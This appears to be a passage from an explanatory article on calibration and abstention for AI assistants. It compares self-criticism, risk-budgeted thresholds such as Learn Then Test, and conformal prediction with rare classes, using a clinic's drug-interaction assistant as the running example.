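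The effect of self-criticism depended on the subject. Okutomi scored the answers with a Brier score that penalizes each abstention by 0.25. Self-criticism improved this score by 0.101 in medical epidemiology, more than in any other subject, but worsened it by 0.064 on technical standards. The improvement had a correlation of 0.88 with the Brier score of the forced answers, but no clear correlation with the uncertainty in the model's stated confidence or with how much that confidence varied between prompts. A clinic would therefore have to mark answers to find its assistant's weak subjects.

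A common way to find doubtful answers is to change the input slightly and see whether the model's answer changes. Okutomi tested a version of this on three open models by adding small random noise to their input and measuring how far their activations moved. On the whole, the activations moved no more for questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently got wrong than for questions it had confidently got right. This is consistent with some confident errors being stable, in which case repeated checks would miss them. The evidence is indirect, though, because the open models may not have made the same errors. Okutomi also wrote or selected the questions without independent reviewers, and each subject had only 35 to 64 of them. Even a perfect score on 64 questions would not rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

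### Thresholds with a limit on risk

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests whether stated probabilities are good enough to set a safety threshold. System One models return a score between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text, and their makers advertise the scores as calibrated probabilities. A company might use such a model to block messages that are likely to be harmful. If the scores are calibrated and the company wants at most 5% of the messages it lets through to be harmful, it can block every message that scores 0.05 or higher.

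Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of setting the threshold on six datasets covering harmful messages, attacks on AI systems and document search. The first was to trust the score, as in this example. The second was to choose the most permissive threshold that kept the risk within the limit on a set of marked examples. The third, Learn Then Test, accepts a threshold only if a statistical test on those examples rules out a risk above the limit, with a 10% chance of error. The table covers limits from 5% to 50%. The average excess counts results within the limit as zero.

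| Threshold | Results measured | Over the limit | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the score | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Fits the marked examples | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The second method exceeded the limit most often, but usually by only a little. It targets the limit itself, so chance alone should put about half of its results above the limit. Trusting the score caused the severe failures. Learn Then Test avoided them largely because it often certified no threshold. At a limit of 5%, it certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 cases, and without one the system must block every message.

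Average calibration was a poor guide to whether a model could be used safely. The model Jev had a calibration error of 0.034 on one set of harmful messages but 0.290 on a search task. On another search task, the small model Kev's calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.160 after further training. Yet only the further-trained version got a certified threshold at a limit of 15%, because it separated relevant from irrelevant documents much better (AUROC 0.81 against 0.60).

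Sample size also limits how low a risk can be certified on high-stakes questions. Even with no errors, Learn Then Test needs at least 45 marked examples below the threshold to certify a risk of 5%. It would need about 2,300 to certify a risk of one in 1,000, but the largest set available for choosing thresholds had 1,051.

### Conformal prediction and the rare case

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Suppose the clinic has marked pairs of drugs as "safe" or "dangerous", and a model assigns each label a probability. For every marked pair, the clinic records how far the correct label's probability falls short of 1, then finds the cutoff that about 90% of these shortfalls don't exceed. For a new pair, the set contains each label whose shortfall is within the cutoff. If the set has exactly one label, the assistant answers. If the set has both labels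 or neither, the assistant refers the patient.

If the new pairs come from the same population as the marked ones, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. But this is an average over all pairs, so if 20 pairs in 1,000 are dangerous, the method can reach 90% by including the correct label for 900 of the 980 safe pairs and none of the dangerous ones.

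*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports failures close to this extreme. The study tested conformal methods on 15 datasets with a rare class, such as fraudulent payments or malignant lesions, and treated a missed rare case as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The models were ordinary tabular classifiers, not language models. With a 90% coverage target, the standard method covered only 30.5% of the rare cases on average. On a truck dataset where 1.7% of cases were failures, it covered 0.8% of the failures with one family of models.

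The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each label. This raised coverage of the rare class to 92.2%, but the share of cases without exactly one answer rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, so human reviewers would have had about three times as much work.

Separate cutoffs also let the clinic treat the two errors differently. It could require 99.5% coverage for dangerous pairs and accept 90% for safe ones. The 99.5% requirement needs at least 199 marked dangerous pairs, because with fewer, every set has to include "dangerous" and the assistant can never call a pair safe. The 99.5% is an average over the possible samples of marked pairs, so the cutoff from one sample may give lower coverage.

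Even then, the guarantee covers the share of dangerous pairs whose set includes "dangerous". But a patient whose assistant has just called two drugs safe together needs to know how often such an answer is wrong, and that depends on how common dangerous pairs are. Suppose the assistant calls 90% of safe pairs safe, and 10% of dangerous ones. If 20 pairs in 1,000 are dangerous, then 2 of the 884 pairs it calls safe are dangerous, or 0.2%. At a hospital where 200 in 1,000 are dangerous, that rises to 20 of 740, or 2.7%, although the assistant's coverage of each label hasn't changed.

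Coverage can also fall if the dangerous pairs change. When a new drug comes into use, the marked pairs don't include it, and the model may give a high probability of "safe" to combinations it has hardly seen. Learn Then Test has the same weakness because it also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the examples. Until staff have marked enough pairs that include the new drug, the clinic has no guarantee for questions about it and should have the assistant refer those questions.
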